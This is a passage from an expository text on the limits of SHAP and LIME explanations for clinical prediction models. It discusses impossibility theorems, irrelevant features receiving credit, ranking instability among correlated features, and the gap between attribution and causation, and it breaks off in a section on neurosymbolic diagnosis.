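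*Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models* (2026), which uses electrical signals from eye movements, reports a similar pattern. The correlation between SHAP's and LIME's rankings was 0.83 for a random forest but only 0.24 for a single decision tree. A single tree may ignore many of the 31 features, which would make much of the order at the bottom of each ranking random. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* found even lower correlations when it compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time and measures the loss of accuracy. No two of the three rankings had a correlation above 0.11.

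These figures aren't directly comparable, because overlap between short lists and correlation across all features measure different things. But they show that agreement on one model doesn't reliably predict agreement on another.

### Why agreement settles so little

SHAP and LIME are too closely related for their agreement to count as independent confirmation. Sarpong and Commey describe Kernel SHAP as a special case of LIME's approach, and the same unrealistic patient data can distort both tools' explanations.

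SHAP and LIME can also leave out the same information. For the sepsis patient, LIME with equal weights and SHAP with the no-signs baseline both give 0.30 to lactate, 0.30 to blood pressure and 0 to fever. Neither list shows that most of the risk comes from the lactate and blood pressure signs occurring together.

Agreement between SHAP and LIME also does not protect against deliberate concealment. Patel notes that researchers have shown someone can build a model so that both tools miss the feature it relies on.

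When SHAP and LIME disagree, one or both may be wrong, but both can also be correct because they measure different things. For the sepsis patient, LIME with a narrow kernel gives lactate 0.50, which is how far the score would fall if the lactate were normal. Compared with the hospital's population, SHAP gives lactate 0.20, which is its share of the difference between this patient's score and the average score. Choosing the explanation that looks more medically sensible would test only its plausibility, and could easily favour one that mentioned fever even if the model did not use fever.

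If only one of SHAP and LIME lists a feature, a developer can test the model directly by changing that feature to another value that is realistic for the patient and checking whether the prediction changes. If it does, the model is using the feature for this patient. The test doesn't show how much of the predicted risk to attribute to the feature, and it can miss a feature the model uses when another feature carries similar information.

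## What can exact Shapley values fail to tell us?

A feature can have a Shapley value of exactly zero even though a small change to it would greatly change the patient's prediction. A feature can also have a positive Shapley value even though raising the feature would lower the prediction. Both problems remain when Shapley values are computed exactly, so better sampling doesn't fix them. SHAP compares the patient with a reference population, which doesn't show how the model would respond if the patient's own values changed.

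### A model with one input

Suppose a model uses body temperature alone to predict a patient's risk of death. The predicted risk is 0.05 at 37°C and rises by 0.10 for every degree above or below that. Because temperature is the only feature, its Shapley value is the patient's predicted risk minus the average predicted risk. On a ward where half the patients are at 37°C and half at 39°C, that average is 0.15.

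A patient at 36°C has a predicted risk of 0.15, the same as the ward average, so temperature gets an attribution of 0. Yet one degree warmer would lower the predicted risk to 0.05, and one degree colder would raise it to 0.25. The attribution would still be 0 in a steeper model. If the risk rose by 0.20 for each degree colder, the patient's risk and the ward average would both be 0.25.

The sign of a Shapley value can mislead too. Patients at 35°C and 39°C both have a predicted risk of 0.25, so temperature gets +0.10 for both. A higher temperature would lower the first patient's predicted risk and raise the second's, but a waterfall plot would show the same red bar for each.

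Predictions for other patients also affect the attribution. The table below keeps the model the same between 35°C and 37°C and changes only the risk at 39°C:

| Predicted risk at 39°C | Ward average | Attribution for the patient at 36°C (risk 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.10 |

In every row, raising this patient's temperature by one degree would lower the predicted risk by 0.10. Whether the attribution is positive, zero or negative depends on the predicted risk at a different temperature from the patient's own.

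Leaving out the average wouldn't work. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that attributions can't add up to the prediction itself if features with no effect must get zero. For example, if a model gives everyone a risk of 0.15, no feature has any effect, so every attribution is 0 and they can't add up to 0.15.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the temperature example reflects a general problem. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, means that the attributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction.

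Linearity means that if a model adds up separate one-feature formulas, each feature must get the attribution it would get if its own formula were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the patient.

The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around the patient's value and that part of the reference population lies outside the range of interest, as the patients at 39°C do. The family of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with straight-line segments further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

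Now imagine that someone uses the attributions to choose between two possible behaviours, for example that raising the feature raises the output or that it lowers it. Bilodeau and colleagues score this like a diagnostic test. Specificity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour when it is present, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second, each measured on the model where the reader does worst. The theorem is:

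specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss scores 0.5 + 0.5, and always giving the same answer scores 1 + 0. So no way of reading the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing. The same limit applies to judging whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all.

The proof works like the temperature table. Bilodeau and colleagues can take any behaviour near the patient and any attribution, and construct a model that has both by adjusting its predictions further from the patient. Two models with opposite behaviours near the patient can therefore have the same attribution, and someone who sees only the attribution can't tell them apart.

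The theorem doesn't apply to every model. In a linear model, dividing a feature's attribution by the difference between the patient's value and the average gives the slope, unless the patient's value is exactly average. As stated, the theorem also doesn't cover eCARTv5 or Sepsis ImmunoScore, because they use decision trees, whose outputs change in steps, and the proof needs sloping lines. But trees can have the same problem, since a tree can reproduce the temperature example by giving the same risks at 35, 36, 37 and 39°C.

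### Do ordinary models behave this badly?

The most natural objection to the theorem is probably that a worst-case result need not describe typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues tried to answer it with a family of simple curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x, drawing a at random from a normal distribution. For suitable reference populations, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of the curve at x = 1 in a quarter to a half of cases. These curves are too simple for the main theorem to apply, so the problem can arise even in simple models.

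They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and shellfish) and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and picked 20 test examples. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in each direction and recorded the model's output. Then they checked whether attributions could predict two things: whether raising the feature gave a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

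SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. On some tabular tasks, LIME and the plain gradient (the model's slope at the example) did much better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues drew LIME's variants close to each example, but the public software's default settings are often hardly local, so the LIME result supports local sampling more than it supports LIME as people usually run it. The image test was harsh because it assessed ten individual pixels per image, and a single pixel rarely matters much to anyone reading a heatmap. None of the datasets came from patient care.

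These findings are consistent with the removal tests in the previous section, where SHAP's top features moved predictions far more than random ones did. Those tests replaced features with neutral values, which is close to the comparison SHAP makes. Bilodeau and colleagues studied small changes around the values a case already had, and SHAP can do badly at that task even when it does well on removal tests.

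### A zero in a clinical-trial study

Misreading a Shapley value of zero can have practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study in which Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to judge how the eligibility criteria of cancer trials affected the hazard ratio, which compares death rates between two groups. Liu and colleagues interpreted values close to zero as identifying criteria "that had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival".

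The theorem is about inputs that vary continuously, so it doesn't strictly apply to trial criteria, which are either used or dropped. The inference is still unsafe, because effects can cancel. In a trial with two criteria, adding the first might lower the hazard ratio by 0.05 if the second is absent and raise it by 0.05 if the second is present. The first criterion's Shapley value would then be 0, even though dropping it would change the hazard ratio in either case.

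### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend settling on a precise question and then running the model to answer it. To find out whether a prediction is sensitive to one feature, a developer can try n random values near the patient's own and see whether any of them moves the output by more than a chosen amount, ε. This never raises a false alarm, and the chance of detecting a sensitive model is:

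1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is how far the feature may move and L is the steepest slope the model can have. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, five runs give a 92 percent chance of detection. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, for ten features and the same limits, about 20,000 runs would give a detection rate above 90 percent.

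For a question about one laboratory value, then, direct testing is cheap, and it can even take fewer runs than SHAP.

### An irrelevant feature that ranks first

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, criticise SHAP on logical grounds. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at the patient's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

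In the invented sepsis score, high lactate and low blood pressure together guarantee a risk of 0.65, but neither does so alone. Both are relevant. Fever is irrelevant, which is consistent with its SHAP value of 0.

Exact Shapley values don't always agree with which features are relevant to a prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) works through a decision tree with four yes/no features. A hospital equivalent would be a laboratory system that flags a sample for retesting if the sample is fresh and exactly one of three related tests is abnormal. For a fresh sample with three normal results, the output is 0, meaning no flag.

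The three normal test results alone guarantee no flag. The sample's freshness doesn't matter, because an old sample with the same results wouldn't be flagged either. Changing any one of the results would trigger the flag.

Marques-Silva and Huang assume that every combination of inputs is equally likely. Freshness then gets its Shapley value from these steps:

| Normal results already known | Chance of a flag before learning that the sample is fresh | Chance after | Change |
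|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has a weight of 1/4, so freshness gets +0.17 and each of the three tests gets −0.12. Freshness therefore has the largest attribution, although it is irrelevant and contributes nothing in the only row where all three test results are known.

### How common are such cases?

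Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 functions of four yes/no features that don't give the same output every time. They report how many functions show each problem for at least one of their 16 possible inputs. Their counts also allow a stricter measure, the share of all inputs affected:

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero attribution | 99.67% | At most 75% |
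| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | At most 10% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.90% | At most 4% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The last column would matter more to someone looking at a single explanation. By that measure, irrelevant features very often receive non-zero credit, but a badly wrong ranking is much rarer.

These counts also cover every possible function, most of which look nothing like a clinical model. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such cases exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features, so they are not limited to tiny models. The proof doesn't show that they are frequent. It guarantees that at least 14 of the about 4.3 billion functions with five inputs give zero attribution to a relevant feature.

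The Shapley values also depend on the assumption that all inputs are equally likely. If nine in ten samples were fresh and each test were abnormal one time in twenty, independently, freshness would get only +0.007 and each test −0.043. That ranking would be sensible, though freshness would still get some credit.

Exact Shapley values can fail more completely for models with numerical outputs. *Explainability is Not a Game*, in the revised version published in *Communications of the ACM*, compares two decision trees that predict how many activities a college student will join. Both predict 1 for every honours student, whatever the student's background or subject. They differ only in their predictions for non-honours students who study arts, which are 4 and 7 in one tree and 2 and 3 in the other.

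For an honours student who studies science, honours status is the only relevant feature. It ranks first in the second tree, with an attribution of +0.28, but gets 0 in the first tree, where field of study gets −0.50. As with the temperature model, the explanations differ because the trees make different predictions for other people, even though their prediction for this student is the same.

The problem also occurs in models whose output doesn't jump between values. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a continuous model with two numerical inputs and limited steepness. In the case it explains, the second input can't change the output as long as the first stays fixed, yet SHAP gives the first input 0 and the second 0.5.

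### Two meanings of "no influence"

Much of this dispute is about what it means for a feature to have no influence. Huang and Marques-Silva quote earlier researchers who promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a contribution of 0. Shapley's formula guarantees a 0 only for a feature that never changes the expected output, like fever in the sepsis score. Freshness does change the expected output, because it matters for other samples.

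The counterexamples therefore refute a common reading of SHAP, that a large bar means this patient's prediction depends on that feature, but not the uniqueness theorem. The three normal results explain why the sample has no flag. If the question is instead how the sample differs from the average one, one might reasonably answer that it is fresh, since fresh samples get more flags.

Relevance also has drawbacks. It is all or nothing, so a feature that barely matters is treated the same as one that decides the outcome. For a risk score, someone must choose how large a change in the output counts. The definition also considers every possible combination of inputs, including those no patient could have, so in a model with 97 features, a great many would probably be relevant for some far-fetched combination.

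### Changing what the formula divides

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, argue that Shapley's formula itself isn't at fault. They blame the value function v, which SHAP defines as the average prediction when only some features are known. One of their replacements is much simpler:

v(S) = 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

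For the laboratory sample, only sets that contain all three tests are sufficient, so each test gets 1/3 and freshness gets 0. For the sepsis patient, lactate and blood pressure get 1/2 each. Létoffé and colleagues proved that under this definition a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

However, the new scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk, or by how much. In the temperature model, temperature would get a score of 1 at both 35°C and 39°C. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to these scores, because they don't add up to the difference from the average, but they still don't show the direction of a feature's effect.

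They can also be much harder to compute. Computing them is NP-hard even for some types of model whose ordinary SHAP values are quick to compute, so no known method stays fast as those models grow.

Another repair, called sSHAP, needs less computation. It keeps the standard software but replaces the model's output with a yes/no value for whether that output matches the patient's. On six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs between them, the SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and sSHAP did so for none. But the trees came from the team's own collection of problem cases. For a model that already gives a yes/no output, like the laboratory system, sSHAP can at most reverse the signs, so freshness would still rank first.

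For larger models, the team built nuSHAP, which estimates the scores based on sufficient sets. In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's top five features with SHAP's on 11 datasets. They scored the overlap from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the highest ranks. When they ranked SHAP's attributions by size, ignoring sign, the average overlap was 0.84 for iris flowers, 0.19 for heart-scan measurements and 0 for handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which fits the results for the larger datasets but not for iris.

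The comparison shows that the choice of v matters a great deal in practice, but not that nuSHAP's lists are better. For complex models, nuSHAP uses only a sample of cases to check whether a set of features is sufficient. When there are many features, few sampled cases share even a handful of the patient's values, so a small set can pass because the sample contains no counterexample. The comparison also didn't test whether the lists helped anyone.

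### What survives

The critics' work has had a mixed reception. The NeurIPS conference rejected Huang and Marques-Silva's general proof in 2023, while *Communications of the ACM* published the argument built on the two college trees. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP that accepts its limitations but cites its proven usefulness, its part in scientific discoveries and its more than 34,000 citations. They reply that popularity can't establish rigour and want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP.

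That demand seems too broad, though popularity is indeed a poor defence. When researchers used SHAP to spot swapped operating-room codes, as described earlier, they only needed to see a sudden shift in the attributions. The proofs don't undermine that kind of use. Conclusions need another look when they treat a zero value as proof that a feature doesn't matter, or a positive value as proof that lowering the feature would lower the risk.

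All the worked examples so far assume independent inputs, but clinical measurements are rarely independent. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit on ranking correlated features, which the next section covers.

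## What happens when clinical measurements are correlated?

When measurements are correlated, SHAP can fill in a missing feature in two ways. It can ignore the correlation, which can mean running the model on combinations of values that no patient could have, or it can account for the correlation, which can give credit to features the model doesn't use. Correlation also makes feature rankings depend partly on chance, because two equally accurate models can rely on different features from a correlated group.

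### Why measurements move together

Some clinical features are nearly the same measurement. Radius, perimeter and area all describe the size of one object, and a model that takes several running averages of a patient's oxygen saturation receives much the same number each time. Other features share a cause, such as failing circulation, which lowers blood pressure and tends to raise lactate. Clinicians add correlations too, since a doctor who suspects sepsis may order a lactate test, a blood culture and antibiotics together.

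Correlation between clinical measurements does little harm to predictions, because a model can get the same information from any of the correlated measurements. It does more harm to explanations, because SHAP has to divide the credit for a prediction between measurements that rarely vary separately.

### The sepsis score with correlated features

Suppose that every patient with high lactate in the invented hospital now has a fever, and no other patient does. Half the patients still have high lactate and half have low blood pressure, independently of each other. The score still ignores fever, and the patient with all three signs still has a risk of 0.65.

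The marginal version of SHAP ignores the correlation when it fills in missing values from other patients, while the conditional version uses only patients who match on the known features:

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here x_S is this patient's values for the known features, X_rest is a random patient's values for the others, X is a random patient's full record, and E is the average. The two versions give these predictions:

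| Known about the patient | Ignoring the correlation | Respecting the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fever | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| High lactate | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Low blood pressure | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| High lactate and fever | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Low blood pressure and fever | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| High lactate and low blood pressure | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The two versions differ only when fever is known and lactate is not. In the conditional version, fever implies high lactate, so the expected risk rises.

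Fever adds 0.15 when it comes first, 0.25 when it follows blood pressure alone, and nothing once lactate is known. With Shapley's weights, its total is 1/3 × 0.15 + 1/6 × 0.25, or about 0.092. Lactate's total is the same. Blood pressure adds 0.15 when it comes first and 0.25 otherwise, so its total is 1/3 × 0.15 + 2/3 × 0.25, or about 0.217.

| | Lactate | Blood pressure | Fever |
|---|---|---|---|
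| Ignoring the correlation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Respecting the correlation | 0.092 | 0.217 | 0.092 |

Both rows add up to 0.40, the gap between this patient's risk and the average. But in the row that accounts for the correlation, blood pressure gets much more credit than lactate, even though the two have identical roles in the formula, because part of lactate's credit goes to fever.

### Which question does each answer fit?

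Ignoring the correlation is suitable for finding out which inputs the model uses. If a nurse suspects a faulty thermometer, fever's attribution of 0 is useful because correcting the temperature would not change the score. For finding out which findings carry information about the risk, it is more suitable to account for the correlation, since a doctor who knows only that a patient has a fever can expect a score of 0.40, not 0.25.

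Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither goal in the title is right in general. They trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people in a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the list of features to explain, the conditional version gave it credit and the other features' relative importance fell.

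*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) objects to crediting features the model doesn't use and favours marginal attributions. But such credit can sometimes be useful. If developers remove a sensitive feature such as ethnicity, a model may still depend on it through correlated features, and conditional attributions could reveal this. Chen and colleagues point out that simpler checks, such as looking at the correlations directly, can also reveal it.

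They also tested each version on a model of loan defaults by replacing each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This was bound to happen because, for a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how far the prediction moves when the feature is replaced with its average.

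The other task, which was closer to medical research, used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The team trained a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also credited genes that the lasso had dropped but that carried the same signal. Marginal attributions did about as well once the team switched to elastic net, a regression that spreads its weight over correlated genes. Elastic net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

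### Patients who could not exist

The marginal version of SHAP runs the sepsis score on patients with fever and normal lactate, though this hospital has never had such a patient. The formula ignores fever, so this causes no error here, but a black-box model's output for such patients can badly distort the explanation.

Suppose a model matches the sepsis score except that it gives a risk of 0.90 to anyone with fever and normal lactate. Its predictions for the hospital's real patients don't change. But for the patient with all three signs, marginal SHAP now gives fever 0.196 and lactate only 0.008. The explanation has changed almost completely because of predictions for people who don't exist. It is true to the model, which does contain this odd behaviour, but it would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know what drives the scores on the ward.

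*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) warns that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a simple linear model. Whether they are wrong depends on the goal, since marginal SHAP values correctly describe a linear model's coefficients. Aas and colleagues extended Kernel SHAP to account for dependence. The extension requires estimating how the features vary together, which is hard when there are many of them and few patients match on several at once.

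They also suggest explaining dependent features as a group. For the sepsis patient, treating lactate and fever as one feature gives the pair and blood pressure 0.20 each, however the missing values are filled in. The doctor can no longer see which of the two measurements the model uses, but can again meaningfully compare the pair with blood pressure.

### Equal models, opposite rankings

Now take a second score that uses fever in place of lactate:

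risk = 0.05 + 0.10F + 0.10H + 0.40FH

Since fever and high lactate always occur together here, the new score gives every patient in the hospital the same risk as the original. No test on the hospital's data could show which is better. Yet marginal SHAP assigns 0.20 to lactate and 0 to fever for the original score, and the reverse for the new score.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads prove that this situation rules out an ideal ranking. They define three properties:

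- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that model gives it the larger attribution.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model under consideration.
- It is complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the prediction, which is also called completeness.)

The theorem requires only that, for correlated features, some models rank them one way and others the opposite way. To prove it, suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it must put either lactate or fever first. If it puts lactate first, then because it is stable, it also does so for the score that uses fever. But that score gives fever the larger attribution, so a faithful ranking must put fever first, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts fever first instead,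 the same contradiction arises with the original score.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The logic is simple, and the more interesting questions are how often real models meet the condition and whether a hospital needs stable rankings at all. A hospital that keeps one model and one explanation method can get the same ranking every time. Instability becomes a problem when the hospital retrains the model, or when researchers elsewhere try to confirm its list of top risk factors.

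Switching to conditional SHAP doesn't generally help. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9, and both are one standard deviation above average for a patient. If a linear model uses only one of them, with a coefficient of 1, conditional SHAP gives that feature 0.55 and the other 0.45. These values are much closer than the 1 and 0 that marginal SHAP gives, but they still swap if the model uses only the other feature.

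### How boosting picks a favourite

Gradient-boosted trees are especially prone to this, according to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026). If the first tree happens to split on a tumour measurement such as perimeter, it removes part of the signal that perimeter shares with area. The errors left for later trees to correct then slightly favour perimeter, so those trees tend to choose it again, and its tiny initial advantage can grow over hundreds of trees.

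A larger model can make rankings less consistent. Caraker and colleagues used simulated data with a correlation of 0.9 and scored how consistent the rankings were between repeated runs, with 1 meaning identical. The usual approach of picking the best single model scored 0.958, while one very large model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938.

The size of the effect is harder to predict. An idealised calculation in *The Attribution Impossibility* gives the favoured feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of the others, where ρ is the correlation, or 5.3 times when ρ is 0.9. In experiments, boosted models split on the favoured feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often, depending on tree depth.

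Random forests should favour one correlated feature over another less strongly than boosted models do, because they train each tree separately. The expected ratio of the features' credit approaches 1 as the number of trees grows, though the team argued this informally and didn't test it. If so, Sepsis ImmunoScore, a random forest, would be less affected than the boosted eCARTv5. Two features with nearly equal credit can still swap ranks, but a reader who checked the values would see that they were close.

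### How often rankings flip in real data

The team trained 50 boosted models on a public breast cancer dataset with 569 samples and 30 features, changing the random seed each time. Two of the features, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", describe the largest cell nuclei in a sample and have a correlation of 0.98. Their ranked order flipped 48 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Published studies have reported a fixed order for these features.

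Correlation alone wasn't enough to cause flips. Average area and the average number of concave points had a correlation of 0.82 but flipped only 2 percent of the time, because one clearly mattered more than the other.

Each seed also changed which patients were used for training and testing, so the experiment somewhat overstates the effect of retraining alone. Of the 435 feature pairs, 37 percent flipped more than a tenth of the time. This fell to 23 percent when the team kept the training and test patients fixed. When the software did no random sampling, all 50 models gave identical rankings, but training on different subsets of patients brought the flips back. Fixing the seed therefore won't prevent flips when a hospital updates its model with new patients.

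Neural networks did worse, with 87 percent of pairs unstable. Most of this instability came from the models themselves, since only 11 percent of pairs were unstable when the team explained one fixed network 20 times with different background samples.

To see how common the problem is, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads trained 20 boosted models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 flipped in more than 10 percent of the models. Fifty-two datasets, or 68 percent, were unstable. The share was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for those with 20 to 99. eCARTv5, with 97 features, falls in the second group.

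A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair, so the 68 percent doesn't mean that most rankings are mostly wrong. The team considers the figure conservative because 20 models will often miss a pair that is only just unstable. But a pair that truly flips 5 percent of the time still has about a 1 in 13 chance of being flagged, so a dataset with many such pairs has many chances to be wrongly counted as unstable. The team also reports instability in six of nine healthcare datasets, but two of the nine cover software defects and the biodegradability of chemicals.

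The survey measured overall rankings, while a clinician usually sees an explanation for one patient. The closest evidence comes from a simulation of loan decisions with correlated types of income. Among 6,602 rejected applicants, 43 percent got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models produced the explanation.

### Averaging over many models

The proposed remedy is to train many models independently, compute SHAP values for each, and average those values. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads call this DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). The hospital keeps using its original model for predictions, and only the explanation changes.

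Averaging the marginal attributions across the two sepsis scores gives 0.10 for lactate, 0.10 for fever and 0.20 for blood pressure. Lactate and fever are tied, so the ranking is stable but no longer complete. The tie is correct because the two features can't be separated using the data.

In practice, averages are rarely exactly equal, so the team uses a statistical test to decide what counts as a tie:

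Z = |average difference between the two attributions| / (s / √M)

Here M is the number of models and s is the standard deviation of the difference between models. If Z is below 1.96, they recommend treating the features as tied or training more models.

In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models cut the flip rate within correlated groups from 18.7 to 3.7 percent. The most unstable pair in the breast cancer data still flipped 30 percent of the time with 25 models. The reported rate drops to zero with 50, but the team had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 used the same models and gave the same result. The team's formula suggests that this pair needs about 120 models.

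The full procedure in *First-Mover Bias* trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the weaker ones and averages up to 30 that rely on different features. On the breast cancer data, it raised the consistency score from 0.38 to 0.93. Simply averaging models retrained with different seeds reached 0.86, so most of the benefit comes from averaging independent models rather than from the selection.

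Averaging takes extra computing time, and the average no longer describes the model in use. If the hospital runs the score that uses lactate, a wrong lactate value could change a patient's risk by 0.50 and a wrong temperature would change nothing, yet the averaged explanation gives the two measurements equal importance. Staff need the attributions from their own model to find a bad input. *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends showing those attributions alongside the average, with a warning that they are unstable. The average or a group total is better for a published list of risk factors, since readers will assume that the list applies beyond one training run.

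### Why an attribution is not a causal effect

A faithful, stable ranking can still suggest the wrong treatment. The 2015 model mentioned earlier, which rated patients with asthma as lower-risk, is an example, and invented numbers help explain the mechanism.

Suppose one in ten pneumonia patients has asthma, and doctors send every patient with asthma to intensive care, where 5 percent die. On an ordinary ward, 20 percent of them would have died. Patients without asthma go to the ordinary ward, and 10 percent die. A model trained on these records would correctly predict a 5 percent risk of death with asthma and 10 percent without, for an average of 9.5 percent. For a patient with asthma, SHAP gives the condition a value of −4.5 percentage points, which makes a dangerous condition look protective. If the hospital used the low score to move patients with asthma to the ordinary ward, their risk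 would be 20 percent, four times the prediction.

Averaging over many models wouldn't help, because each would learn the same pattern. Adding intensive care as a feature wouldn't help either. It always accompanies asthma in these records, so one model could put the weight on intensive care and another on asthma, and both would make the same predictions. The hospital has no records of asthmatic patients on the ordinary ward, so the data can't show what would happen to them there.

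Researchers often call marginal attributions "interventional", which makes this mistake easier to make. The term refers to changing the model's inputs, not to intervening on the patient. Sarpong and Commey note that most attribution methods measure associations, which can be interpreted as causal only under assumptions that studies rarely state and that the data meet even less often.

Attieh, Al Hazzouri and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, describe a boosted model that predicted heart problems in 4,960 patients receiving cancer immunotherapy. Its important features included not taking ACE inhibitors or diuretics, two common types of heart and blood pressure drug. Attieh and colleagues think these features more plausibly reflect patients' heart health, or doctors' reasons for prescribing, than a cause of the heart problems. A large attribution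 for "no ACE inhibitor" would therefore be a poor reason to prescribe one.

A randomised trial can provide such a reason. In one that Attieh and colleagues cite, doctors gave the ACE inhibitor enalapril to 56 of 114 patients whose blood tests showed heart damage after high-dose chemotherapy. Over the following year, the heart's pumping function fell sharply in 43 percent of the untreated patients and in none of those who took the drug.

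## How does a neurosymbolic system reach a diagnosis?

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network, which can take in raw data such as an X-ray, with symbols that people can read, such as named findings and rules. In some medical systems, the network detects findings and rules combine them into a diagnosis. In others, the network makes its own estimate and rules adjust it. In a third group, the network makes the diagnosis alone and researchers later extract rules that imitate the network. Those extracted rules are post-hoc explanations, like those LIME and SHAP produce.

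### A family with disputed boundaries

*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes neurosymbolic AI as a family of methods that learn from data and reason logically. Neural networks cope well with noisy images and text, but they are much harder to follow than rule-based systems, which break down when information is incomplete. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, could list the rules behind a diagnosis but could not interpret X-rays.

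Researchers disagree about which systems count as neurosymbolic. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, note that the field has no generally accepted formal definition, and that one well-known scheme lists six ways of joining the learning and reasoning parts, some much looser than others. Jiménez-Ruiz, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic AI in Medicine*, list further open questions: whether the learning part must be a neural network, whether the reasoning must follow strict logic, and whether large language models count on their own, since they work with words.

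A hospital can't tell from the label "neurosymbolic" what a doctor will be able to see. *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Explainable Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Singh, Tenali and colleagues, 2026) used speech and language models to turn 162 recordings of word-fluency tests into measures such as speech rate. A language model also drafted a Bayesian network, a map of how variables influence one another's probabilities, which linked the measures to cognitive impairment. The system produces general statements about whether a measure tends to rise or fall with impairment, but despite the paper's title, it doesn't diagnose anyone.

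*Symbols and Neurons*, by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, reviews 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain neural networks, in medicine and other fields. In 79 of them, researchers extracted symbols from an already trained network. In another 71, they fed knowledge into the training, and in the remaining 123 they built mixed systems. Few of the studies tested the explanations on people.

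### A rule for fluid around the lungs

Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues give a simple example of a medical rule: if a chest X-ray shows an enlarged heart and an obscured diaphragm, the patient has a pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Similarly, the 0.40 in the invented sepsis score applies only when lactate is high and blood pressure is low. But a laboratory reports lactate as a number, whereas a neural network has to detect an enlarged heart from pixels, and its result is rarely certain.

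Suppose the network gives the enlarged heart a score of 0.9 and the obscured diaphragm 0.8. Ordinary logic only accepts true or false. Fuzzy logic accepts any value in between, and it has several versions of "and":

| Version of "and" | Formula | Result for 0.9 and 0.8 | Change if the heart score rises by 0.01 | Change if the diaphragm score rises by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | a × b | 0.72 | +0.008 | +0.009 |
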